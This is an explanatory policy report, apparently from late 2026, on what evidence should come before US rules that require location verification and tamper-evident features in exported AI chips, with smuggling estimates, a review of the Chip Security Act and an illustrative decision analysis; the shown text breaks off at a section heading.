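# What evidence should governments require before mandating location checks and tamper-evident features in AI chips?

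## What would be mandated, and where the proposals stand

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models in data centres. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells the older H100 and H200, the later Blackwell products, and the newest line, Vera Rubin. The United States restricts where these chips may go, mainly to keep the best of them out of China, but smugglers have taken them there anyway. Congress is now close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require every advanced AI chip sent abroad to have some way of showing whether it has ended up in a forbidden place. How much evidence the government should have before imposing such a rule depends on what the rule would require, and successive versions of the Act have had rather different requirements.

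### Export controls and the route a chip takes

Under export controls, the government lists sensitive goods and technologies, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to certain countries must first get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the list for goods with both civilian and military uses, decides on licences and investigates violations. Since October 2022 the list has covered advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. The reasoning is that computing power limits how large an AI model a country can train and how widely it can run one, and that such models have military uses. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, argued that exporters need confidence that their chips don't reach the Chinese army.

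The rules on which chips can be sold to China change. The Trump administration has allowed H200 sales to Chinese customers case by case while keeping Blackwell chips off limits, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Whether a chip in Shenzhen has been diverted (moved to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow) therefore depends on its licence and date of sale as well as its model number.

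A chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in machines, often eight to a server, and sell the machines directly to large cloud companies or to distributors and resellers, who sell them on. The last buyer installs them in a data centre and uses the computing power or rents it out. US law has three terms meant to cover all these movements. An *export* takes a chip out of the United States, a *reexport* takes it from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* gives it a new user or a new use within one foreign country. US rules also apply to many chips that never enter the United States, on the grounds that they embody American technology.

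Chips tend to be diverted late in the supply chain, after the designer has been paid. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. BIS, whose resources Transformer calls extremely constrained, then has little evidence beyond the paperwork from the first sale.

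Chinese companies can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting time on chips legally located in data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Location checks would not detect such rentals, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The measures below concern chips that are moved.

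### Three kinds of measure

The leading method is delay-based location verification, often called "ping-based". A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and come back, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location, because the delay could come from distance or a congested network.

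The reply must also come from the right chip, or a smuggler could leave another machine near the landmark server to answer in its place. The method therefore relies on attestation, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically with a secret key stored inside it. Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, which makes satellite positioning a poor substitute.

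Much of this technology already exists as separate parts. Modern AI chips can attest to their identity, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the delay method on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia also has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track the location of processors. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use it. Nobody has built the whole system, which would combine landmark servers near the world's main data centres, exported chips that routinely respond to them, and an agency that acts on the results.

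**Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant features.** Timing a chip's reply helps verify its location only if the key that signs the reply is still inside the chip. Someone who owns a smuggled chip can work for months in a private laboratory to extract the key, and if they succeed, a machine in Malaysia can sign replies for a chip in China. Tamper-resistant features aim to prevent such tampering. Tamper-evident features don't prevent it but leave a trace that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal or a damaged enclosure. Because the trace is useful only if someone checks for it, tamper-evident features require some kind of inspection.

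Other fields have long used devices that respond to tampering or reveal it. Banks keep cryptographic keys in modules that erase them when someone opens the case, and nuclear inspectors put seals on equipment between visits. AI chips already have some protection for their keys, but enclosures or seals that would let an inspector tell whether anyone had opened a chip or its server are mostly still designs.

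The *Chip Security Act* has never included tamper-evident features among its first requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of May 2025 would have made licence holders report any credible information that a chip had been tampered with, including attempts to disable or fool its location check. It left protection against tampering to a second round of requirements. Commerce would have had a year to study these and could have imposed them up to two years after finishing the study, so a binding rule on tamper protection might have come three years after enactment.

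**Records.** The remaining measures track chips through records and inspections. A registry lists each chip's location and current user, and auditors visit data centres to count the chips. A company can also certify that it still has the chips it bought. (Press accounts often call this company attestation, which is different from cryptographic attestation.) All three have existing counterparts. Applicants for an export licence already name the intended user, and BIS officers already check some goods abroad. A registry that followed every advanced chip through each resale would be new. The May 2025 text would have authorised Commerce to keep one and to require licence holders to supply the information.

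Record-keeping requires no changes to the chip, so it is the easiest of these measures to start, but it is also the easiest to cheat. A certificate from a shell company is of little use once the company has vanished. Audits are better, though much depends on how they are done. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, which would give operators time to move incriminating objects before the inspector arrives, and suggests nuclear inspections as the model. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, and the comparison isn't quite exact, because an auditor of AI chips is mostly looking for what is missing. A dishonest operator with advance warning could borrow chips or fill the racks with lookalikes. The practical advice to come unannounced and check serial numbers still applies.

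### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the U.S. House *Chip Security Act* (2025) with sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip have a location verification mechanism before it went abroad.

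The White House's AI Action Plan gave the idea some support that July. It recommended that the government look into whether location checks, including ones that chips can already perform, could help keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. Sponsors of the Act have since presented it as carrying out the plan. The Act does move in the same direction, but it would require a technique that the plan only recommended exploring.

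In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and the trade group TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object, asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' revised *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, had already begun to loosen the requirements by listing on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms alongside delay-based checks.

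On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The rewrite doubled the deadline to one year. It also replaced the requirement that a mechanism verify a chip's location. The mechanism must now allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, but only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. It is much easier to establish that a chip is not in China than to establish where it is. Several kinds of mechanism qualify, including periodic audits and delay-based checks, and Rehman points out that Commerce would choose among them. A later House text, dated 28 June, kept both the one-year deadline and the diversion test (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

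The Commerce Department could satisfy the committee's version of the bill with auditors and spreadsheets, or could require every exporter to run landmark servers, so voting for that version does not commit a legislator to requiring signals from chips. Some of the bill's supporters describe a firmer requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said in early December that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is closer to the May 2025 bill than to the version the committee passed.

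How strict a rule Commerce could reasonably write depends partly on what chipmakers can do, and accounts from the industry differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The remark carries some weight because it goes against the position of Nvidia's trade association. But Nvidia put nothing in writing, Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and the remark doesn't address how well the feature would withstand smugglers' attempts to defeat it.

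The Act's route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), carried by the Office of Senator Banks, reported in mid-July 2026 that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on which chips may be sold to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), but that version had no comparable chip provisions. Whether the final bill would include the chip measures then depended on negotiations to merge the two versions.

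A scandal at Nvidia sped up the three bills. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He returned 11 days later. The businesswoman had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for breaking US export controls. Lawmakers of both parties used the scandal to press for the bills. In early November the administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* reported that by early December the White House was signalling support for some of the measures, and it lists chip tracking among them.

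On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the three bills into the merged defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Eastland, whose 4 December report relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, adds that the bills had changed little and describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" suggests that the bill still takes the committee's flexible approach.

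As of 5 December the Act is not law. Negotiators have not released the text of the package, neither chamber has voted on it, and the president would still have to sign it. Senators disagree over unrelated parts of the bill, including provisions on military cooperation with Israel. If the package fails, Mint expects tighter chip controls to return as a high priority in the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January.

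Other governments have taken part in this debate mainly as critics. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently in response to the tracking proposals, and Nvidia answered that its products contain no kill switches or backdoors. Neither Transformer nor Eastland mentions a similar proposal outside the United States, but their reports are about an American bill, so the omission is weak evidence that no other government is preparing one.

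## Setting the standard of proof

Whether the Commerce Department demands signals from every exported chip or settles for audits, the case for a mandate rests on five claims:

1. Diversion is large enough to matter.
2. The mechanism works in ordinary use, with honest customers and everyday networks.
3. It still works when a smuggler tries to defeat it.
4. It adds to existing enforcement, so that officers learn things they would otherwise have missed and can act on them.
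5. Its benefits exceed its costs.

People often offer evidence for one of the five claims as though it settled another. A seized shipment shows that smuggling happens, but not whether a timed signal would have exposed it. The case for a mandate depends on all five claims, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. Someone who is 80% confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident of all five. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the claims aren't fully independent. For example, a mechanism that fails on ordinary networks is unlikely to work against a smuggler.

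### What would support each claim

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the existence of diversion as beyond dispute, but its exact volume is unknown. Much of the evidence consists of individual cases and smuggling routes. Investigators at C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, mapped paths into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment. Such work proves that chips get through and shows how, but it establishes only a minimum volume. A mandate needs an estimate of the yearly volume, with a range, and a comparison with the computing power China obtains lawfully. In October, Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que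 sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the amount uncovered depends on how much effort goes into the search, and BIS has had few people working on it.

Field trials should determine whether a mechanism works in ordinary use. The two most important measures are the detection rate, which is the share of diverted chips that the mechanism flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of properly located chips that it flags by mistake. Supporters tend to cite a different number. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, puts the median accuracy of delay-based location verification at about 60 miles and infers nearly perfect results at the country level. But a median doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst half of the readings, which produce the false alarms.

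Even a small false alarm rate can swamp an agency with false leads, because honest chips greatly outnumber smuggled ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a million chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them. A mechanism with an 80% detection rate flags 16,000 of the diverted chips. If it also has a 2% false alarm rate, it flags 19,600 honest chips, and more than half of the leads are false. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, it flags only 980 honest chips, and about 94% of the leads are good. A laboratory demonstration on a few chips can't distinguish between these two rates, so governments would need a trial with many chips on many real networks.

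A trial with honest customers reveals little about smugglers. Evidence about them has to come from a red team, testers paid to defeat the mechanism as a real adversary would, with months of access to the hardware and an incentive to succeed. Their report should state how much time and money the attack took and, most importantly, whether the second chip took as much to break as the first.

Arguments about evasion need the same care. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected that someone could route location pings through proxy networks or disable them. Proxies can defeat systems that trust an internet address. They are much less effective against a timed reply that only the chip's own key can sign, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. Hoefer is right that pings can be disabled, since an owner can always unplug a chip. Officials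 therefore have to decide how to treat chips that don't reply, including those in some honest data centres that have no internet connection.

Testing the claim about existing enforcement requires comparing how many diverted chips officers would find with and without the mechanism. Without it, they would probably find few, because BIS has little beyond the paperwork from the first sale. Almost any new information would be useful, provided someone follows it up. The bill would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off, as Infobae points out, so a flag in Shenzhen would start an investigation into whoever sold the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement. Location data will add little if officers can't visit the sites they already suspect.

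The comparison also has to include what companies do without a mandate. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and the company plans physical checks after delivery. Its new rule applies only to foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and it has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose. A shell company that buys servers from a distributor and vanishes is unlikely to install the software. A mandate would add most by reaching buyers like that, so officials should measure its effect on them specifically, because results from large cloud companies would overstate its benefit.

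Finally, one method can be cheaper than another and still not be worth its cost. A companion study summarised in CSET's *Export Controls* finds delay-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. That helps a government that has already decided to verify locations. Whether it should verify them depends on the value of keeping a chip out of China, which has no market price. A break-even calculation partly avoids this problem. The government estimates the cost per diverted chip detected or deterred, then asks whether officials would pay that much to keep one chip away from a Chinese military laboratory.

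### The dispute over who must prove it

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and six other trade associations set out the industry's standard in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They wrote that before Congress enacted any technical requirement, the technology should go through formal standardisation and thorough testing in real conditions, and should prove secure and workable at scale. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, to lead the review. They also asked Congress to fund enforcement agencies properly first and to treat technical mandates as a last resort.

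Much of this is reasonable. The associations noted that nobody had tested the mechanisms against adversaries or across the world's data centres, and that a controlled demonstration misses many of the problems that arise in real use. They also asked for more enforcement money, which is a real alternative to the mandate and belongs in any fair comparison. Their argument is weakest on timing, because Congress can pass a law before the tests are done, order them in that law, and make the requirement depend on their results. The letter also set no deadline for the review, and NIST can be slow. It took eight years, from 2016 to 2024, to produce its first standards for encryption that resists quantum computers. That was a harder task, but a review of chip tracking that took even half as long would outlast a generation or two of AI chips.

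The following March, SIA (2026) described the mechanisms as novel, "untested" and "potentially infeasible". Novelty alone is not an objection. The claim that they are potentially infeasible is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own conduct and statements. The company now requires some customers to use location software and, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". "Untested" is still fair if it means untested by adversaries, because none of this shows how the mechanism would perform against someone determined to cheat. SIA objected only to "on-chip" mechanisms, whereas the bill by then also accepted audits and company certifications.

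The best-known reply comes from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill. It argues that demanding technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate creates a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Taken literally, the criticism is correct, since no one can validate a system at global scale without deploying it globally. But a trial with a few thousand chips in several countries, in which a red team tries to move some of them undetected, would answer most of the associations' technical questions without binding every exporter. The criticism is therefore a good reason to drop the demand for global validation, but it doesn't justify skipping the smaller trial.

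CAIS Action Fund calls a feasibility study an unnecessary delay, since Nvidia admits feasibility and working prototypes exist on the H100. But feasibility is no longer the main question. One H100 prototype took a small team of generalist software engineers a few weeks to build, by its builders' account. That strongly suggests the method is easy to build, but it says little about whether a well-funded smuggler could defeat it.

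Supporters also reply that a mechanism can be useful without being unbeatable, as long as it raises the smuggler's costs. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but still considers it a powerful, cheap deterrent, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The principle is sound, and locks and banknotes depend on it too. Whether it holds here depends on how the cost of cheating grows with the number of chips.

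CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. Suppose a smuggler makes $8,000 profit on each. If faking a location takes $10,000 of laboratory work per chip, smuggling becomes unprofitable. But if an attacker spends $2 million finding a software flaw that can be reused at no extra cost, the attack adds only $200 a chip to a 10,000-chip shipment. Cheating would then cost least per chip in large data centres, the opposite of what the think tank expects. The deterrence argument therefore lowers the standard from "cannot be beaten" to "costs more to beat than the smuggler earns", but showing that a feature meets the lower standard still requires a measurement, and nobody has published one. Buyers backed by a state might also pay well above the commercial price.

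Supporters and opponents of a mandate both have something to gain. Chipmakers earn money on a chip wherever it ends up, and CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A tracking system might also produce evidence against their own distributors. Hoefer, who argues against the bill, is a government relations strategist in Washington. GeoComply, whose *The Chip Security Act* promotes location verification, sells geolocation technology. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a good reason not to let a chipmaker or a vendor judge the decisive test. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers in any full system, and the same reasoning applies to trials.

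Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence stays unclear. It makes sense to place the duty on chipmakers by requiring them to supply hardware, access and data for testing, and to not let them benefit from gaps in the evidence that they could have filled. Nvidia designs most of the chips, controls their firmware (the low-level software built into them) and now has location data on more than 100,000 of them. It could have run a public trial at any time since 2025. But the risk of losing should stay with a government that wants to impose a worldwide requirement. It should have to show that the mechanism works, because honest customers will be harmed if it doesn't.

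CSET's advice falls between the two camps. It says that if policymakers want location verification, regulators should first let each responsible company choose its method, so that the industry can develop and test solutions. BIS should then decide whether to mandate a particular one. This is a mandate of sorts, since every company would have to adopt some method, but any costly commitment to a single technology would come after testing.

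### What US law requires

President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and to adopt a rule only if they can reasonably conclude that the benefits justify the costs. Rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more need a fuller analysis. The order excludes many military and foreign affairs rules but covers those on exports of non-defence goods, so it would ordinarily apply to a chip-tracking rule. However, it gives nobody a right to sue an agency that does the analysis badly or not at all.

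The White House budget office gives official guidance on the method in Circular A-4, but agencies also need data, tools and skills to apply it. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a paper by someone who commented on the circular's 2023 draft revision, observes that few commenters addressed those needs. The lack of data would be a serious problem for BIS, because the main benefit of its rule depends on how many chips are smuggled, which no one knows.

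Two other safeguards normally back up the executive order. An agency must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important evidence. Export controls are largely exempt from both. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions carried out under the Export Controls Act of 2018 from the standard requirements for rulemaking and the standard provisions for court review, with two exceptions that concern procedures for penalising companies. BIS can still invite comments, and often does, but this section doesn't require it to. The only required explanation is to Congress. The president must notify two committees in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and give its intent and rationale.

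The exemption covers functions under the 2018 law. If the Chip Security Act passes as a separate statute, its rules may or may not be exempt, depending on how Congress words it and which powers Commerce uses. Commerce could also act without the new law, since it already has broad authority to block or allow chip exports, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains.

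US vehicle safety law is an example of a stricter regime. It requires each motor vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, and manufacturers can challenge a standard in court. In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a braking standard that in practice forced truck makers to fit antilock systems, which proved unreliable on the road. In 1978 a federal appeals court, in *Paccar v. NHTSA*, suspended that part of the standard until the agency had more convincing data from vehicles in use. The agency later ran a trial on 200 truck tractors in commercial fleets, and in 1995 it successfully reintroduced the antilock requirement.

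The comparison has limits, because truck brakes must withstand bad weather and poor maintenance but not sabotage by a hostile government. Publishing every test result for a chip mechanism would help the people trying to defeat it. Speed also matters more in export control, because public notice of a coming restriction lets buyers stock up. These are decent reasons to keep the exemption for adding a product or company to a control list, but they apply less well to a requirement that engineers must build and thousands of customers must live with for years. A bad requirement of that kind could stay in force for a long time without a court reviewing the data behind it, so if Congress wants a standard of proof, it will have to write one into the Act or insist on one through oversight.

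### Mandate now, pilot first or do nothing

An example with invented figures illustrates how strong the evidence has to be. A mandate would run for five years. The mechanism has a 60% chance of working, meaning that it detects or deters enough smuggling to matter, even against adversaries. If it works, each year of the mandate averts $1 billion of harm after running costs, including all the harm that chips smuggled that year would have done over their working lives. If it fails, it averts no harm, and the country permanently loses $4 billion from redesigning products and losing foreign customers to other suppliers. A pilot takes a year, costs $50 million, averts no harm while it runs, and reliably reveals whether the mechanism works.

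Mandating now has an expected value of 0.6 × $5 billion minus 0.4 × $4 billion, or $1.4 billion. If the government runs a pilot first, it gives up a year of benefits but issues the mandate only if the mechanism works, so the expected value is 0.6 × $4 billion minus $50 million, or $2.35 billion. Doing nothing is worth zero. Running the pilot first therefore has the highest expected value, even though the mechanism is more likely than not to work.

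To generalize the comparison between mandating now and piloting first, let *p* be the probability that the mechanism works, *B* the harm averted per year, *C* the irreversible cost of failure, *d* the delay in years and *k* the cost of the pilot. If the government skips the pilot, it saves *k* and, with probability *p*, gains *B* × *d* of extra benefit, but with probability 1 − *p* it loses *C*. Mandating now is therefore better only when *p* is greater than (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *B* × *d*), which is 79% in the example.

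| Illustrative case (chance of success 60%) | Mandate now | Pilot first | Do nothing | Chance of success needed to skip the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1.40bn | $2.35bn | 0 | 79% |
| Failure costs $0.5bn instead of $4bn | $2.80bn | $2.35bn | 0 | 30% |
| Pilot takes three years instead of one | $1.40bn | $1.15bn | 0 | 56% |
| Harm averted is $3bn a year instead of $1bn | $7.40bn | $7.15bn | 0 | 56% |

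The standard of proof depends most on how easily the government can undo a mandate. If it can easily undo one that fails, it can learn from the mandate itself, and a 30% chance of success is enough. Software checks and audits are easier to undo than new hardware, because a company can remove a software update but can't recall an enclosure or a redesigned chip without great expense. Tamper-evident features that need new hardware therefore call for stronger evidence before a mandate. But the industry's objection about trust suggests that software and hardware mandates alike could be hard to undo fully, since a foreign customer who leaves for a Chinese supplier because of a tracking rule may not come back when Washington repeals it.

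Waiting also causes irreversible harm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* describes the general method, which treats a rule as an option that an agency can exercise now or later. The agency may learn something valuable by waiting, but delay is especially harmful when the rule would prevent irreversible damage. A chip smuggled during the pilot stays in China and keeps working for years. The formula uses only the product of the size of the harm and the length of the delay, so a three-year pilot and a threefold rise in harm produce the same threshold of 56%. An official who believes that smuggling is doing severe damage should accept weaker evidence and want a shorter pilot.

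Doing nothing is not the best option in any of the four cases, but under the starting assumptions it beats an immediate mandate if the chance of success is below 44%. It also beats the pilot if diversion is so small, or tracking so expensive to run, that even a working mechanism would cost more than it saved. A pilot of the technology could not by itself show whether diversion is that small, so governments have to estimate smuggling alongside the engineering work.

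The assumption that a pilot gives a reliable answer is optimistic. Suppose instead that a working mechanism passes 90% of the time and a failing one passes 20% of the time, perhaps because smugglers save their best attack for later. The value of piloting first then drops from $2.35 billion to $1.79 billion, which is still higher than the value of mandating now. But if every mechanism passes, the value drops to $0.75 billion and the government would do better to skip the pilot, so a pilot is worth the delay only if it can lead the government to reject a mechanism.

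Only the time a pilot adds to the existing schedule counts as delay. If the pilot fits within the year that the committee's version of the Act gives Commerce, *d* falls to zero. On the starting assumptions, Commerce would then have to be about 99% sure of the mechanism to justify skipping the pilot.

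## Measuring the smuggling problem and what tracking would add

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken to China. BIS knows little about what happens to chips after the first sale, and the Chinese authorities have little reason to look, because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them. Researchers have therefore started from court cases, news reports and online advertisements, then scaled up their totals to allow for undetected smuggling.

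### How many chips smugglers divert

Campaigners for the Chip Security Act cite an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate is the median result of a simulation in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range. Most of the total comes from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 sellers, because they and journalists had each found about 70, and 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year.

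The weak point is the assumed sales per seller, which vary almost 60-fold. In the collected news reports, sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year. That average became the bottom of the range because some single orders ran into the thousands. At 200 a year, the same 75 sellers would have sold just 15,000 chips. The overall estimate is therefore very wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

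A newer estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit in which a more powerful Blackwell chip counts as more than one. That is about 466,000 physical chips, and would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the grey market inside China. The two broadly agree, but this is only modest support because many of the grey-market estimate's assumptions come from the CNAS paper.

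The supply-chain estimate depends heavily on two cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, or nearly 90%. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published. Epoch AI discounted the alleged total, then scaled it up because it assumed that only part of the smuggling had come to light. Its central assumption was 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the smuggled total would be 1.5 million at a detected share of 10%, but under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence can't settle which share is closer to the truth.

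Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on either model. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap would equal about 60,000 to 90,000 chips at the $36,000 to $50,000 a chip implied by the campaigners' figures. Some of it could be innocent, because countries differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port.

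C4ADS counted only chips that appeared explicitly in documents, so its totals are far smaller. It found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that the purpose of some shipments was unclear, since chips are also sent to Vietnam for testing.

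| Source | Period | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Number of sellers times assumed sales |
| Epoch AI, smuggling model | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips (660,000 H100-equivalents) | 211,000 to 1.1 million chips | Alleged cases and grey-market reports, scaled up |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–25 | About $3 billion, through Malaysia only | Not given | Mismatch between two countries' customs records |
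| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | 56 chips, plus $13.4 million of shipments | A minimum | Purchases and shipments found in records |

The evidence is good enough to conclude that smuggling mattered in 2024 and 2025. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. The exact volume is still uncertain. In November 2026, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the claim. Epoch AI had assumed at most 50,000 from Megaspeed, so if the allegation is right, Epoch AI's estimate may well be too low.

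None of these estimates covers 2026, when the US government allowed some H200 sales to China and investigators disrupted several large smuggling operations. A mandate would address future smuggling, which could be much smaller or larger than the 2025 figure.

A stocktake would give a better baseline than any of the models. BIS could draw serial numbers at random from sales to higher-risk countries and require the owners to present those chips for inspection. Nvidia has already done something similar at one customer, Megaspeed. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reporting cited by Epoch AI, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the customer's sites. Investigators can ask about the missing 50,000, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can be in storage or in transit. A stocktake across a whole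 region would greatly reduce the need to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia probably knows more than anyone else about who buys its chips, and its account of smuggling has changed considerably in a year. Jensen Huang repeatedly said during 2025 that he had seen no evidence of diversion to China, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. In December 2025, the company said an internal review of Megaspeed had also found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. By October 2026, Nvidia was describing the diversion that others had uncovered as insignificant compared with China's existing capacity.

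On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, also reports that he denied the earlier statements were lies. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, Huang blamed companies far down the supply chain, calling them "our customers' customers' customers".

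The earlier denials deserve little weight. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in some of the boxes. Six months later, Nvidia announced that it had found no evidence of diversion. Inspectors are unlikely to find evidence in boxes they can't open, so both statements can be true. Huang's admission to the Senate carries more weight because it goes against Nvidia's interests, but he gave no figure for the volume. He also said Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

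Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chair, offered a harsher explanation after hearing Nvidia's general counsel in private, comparing the company's controls to those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Whether the cause was weak controls or blocked inspections, a government can't set its baseline from what Nvidia has noticed.

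### Whether tracking would have caught the known cases

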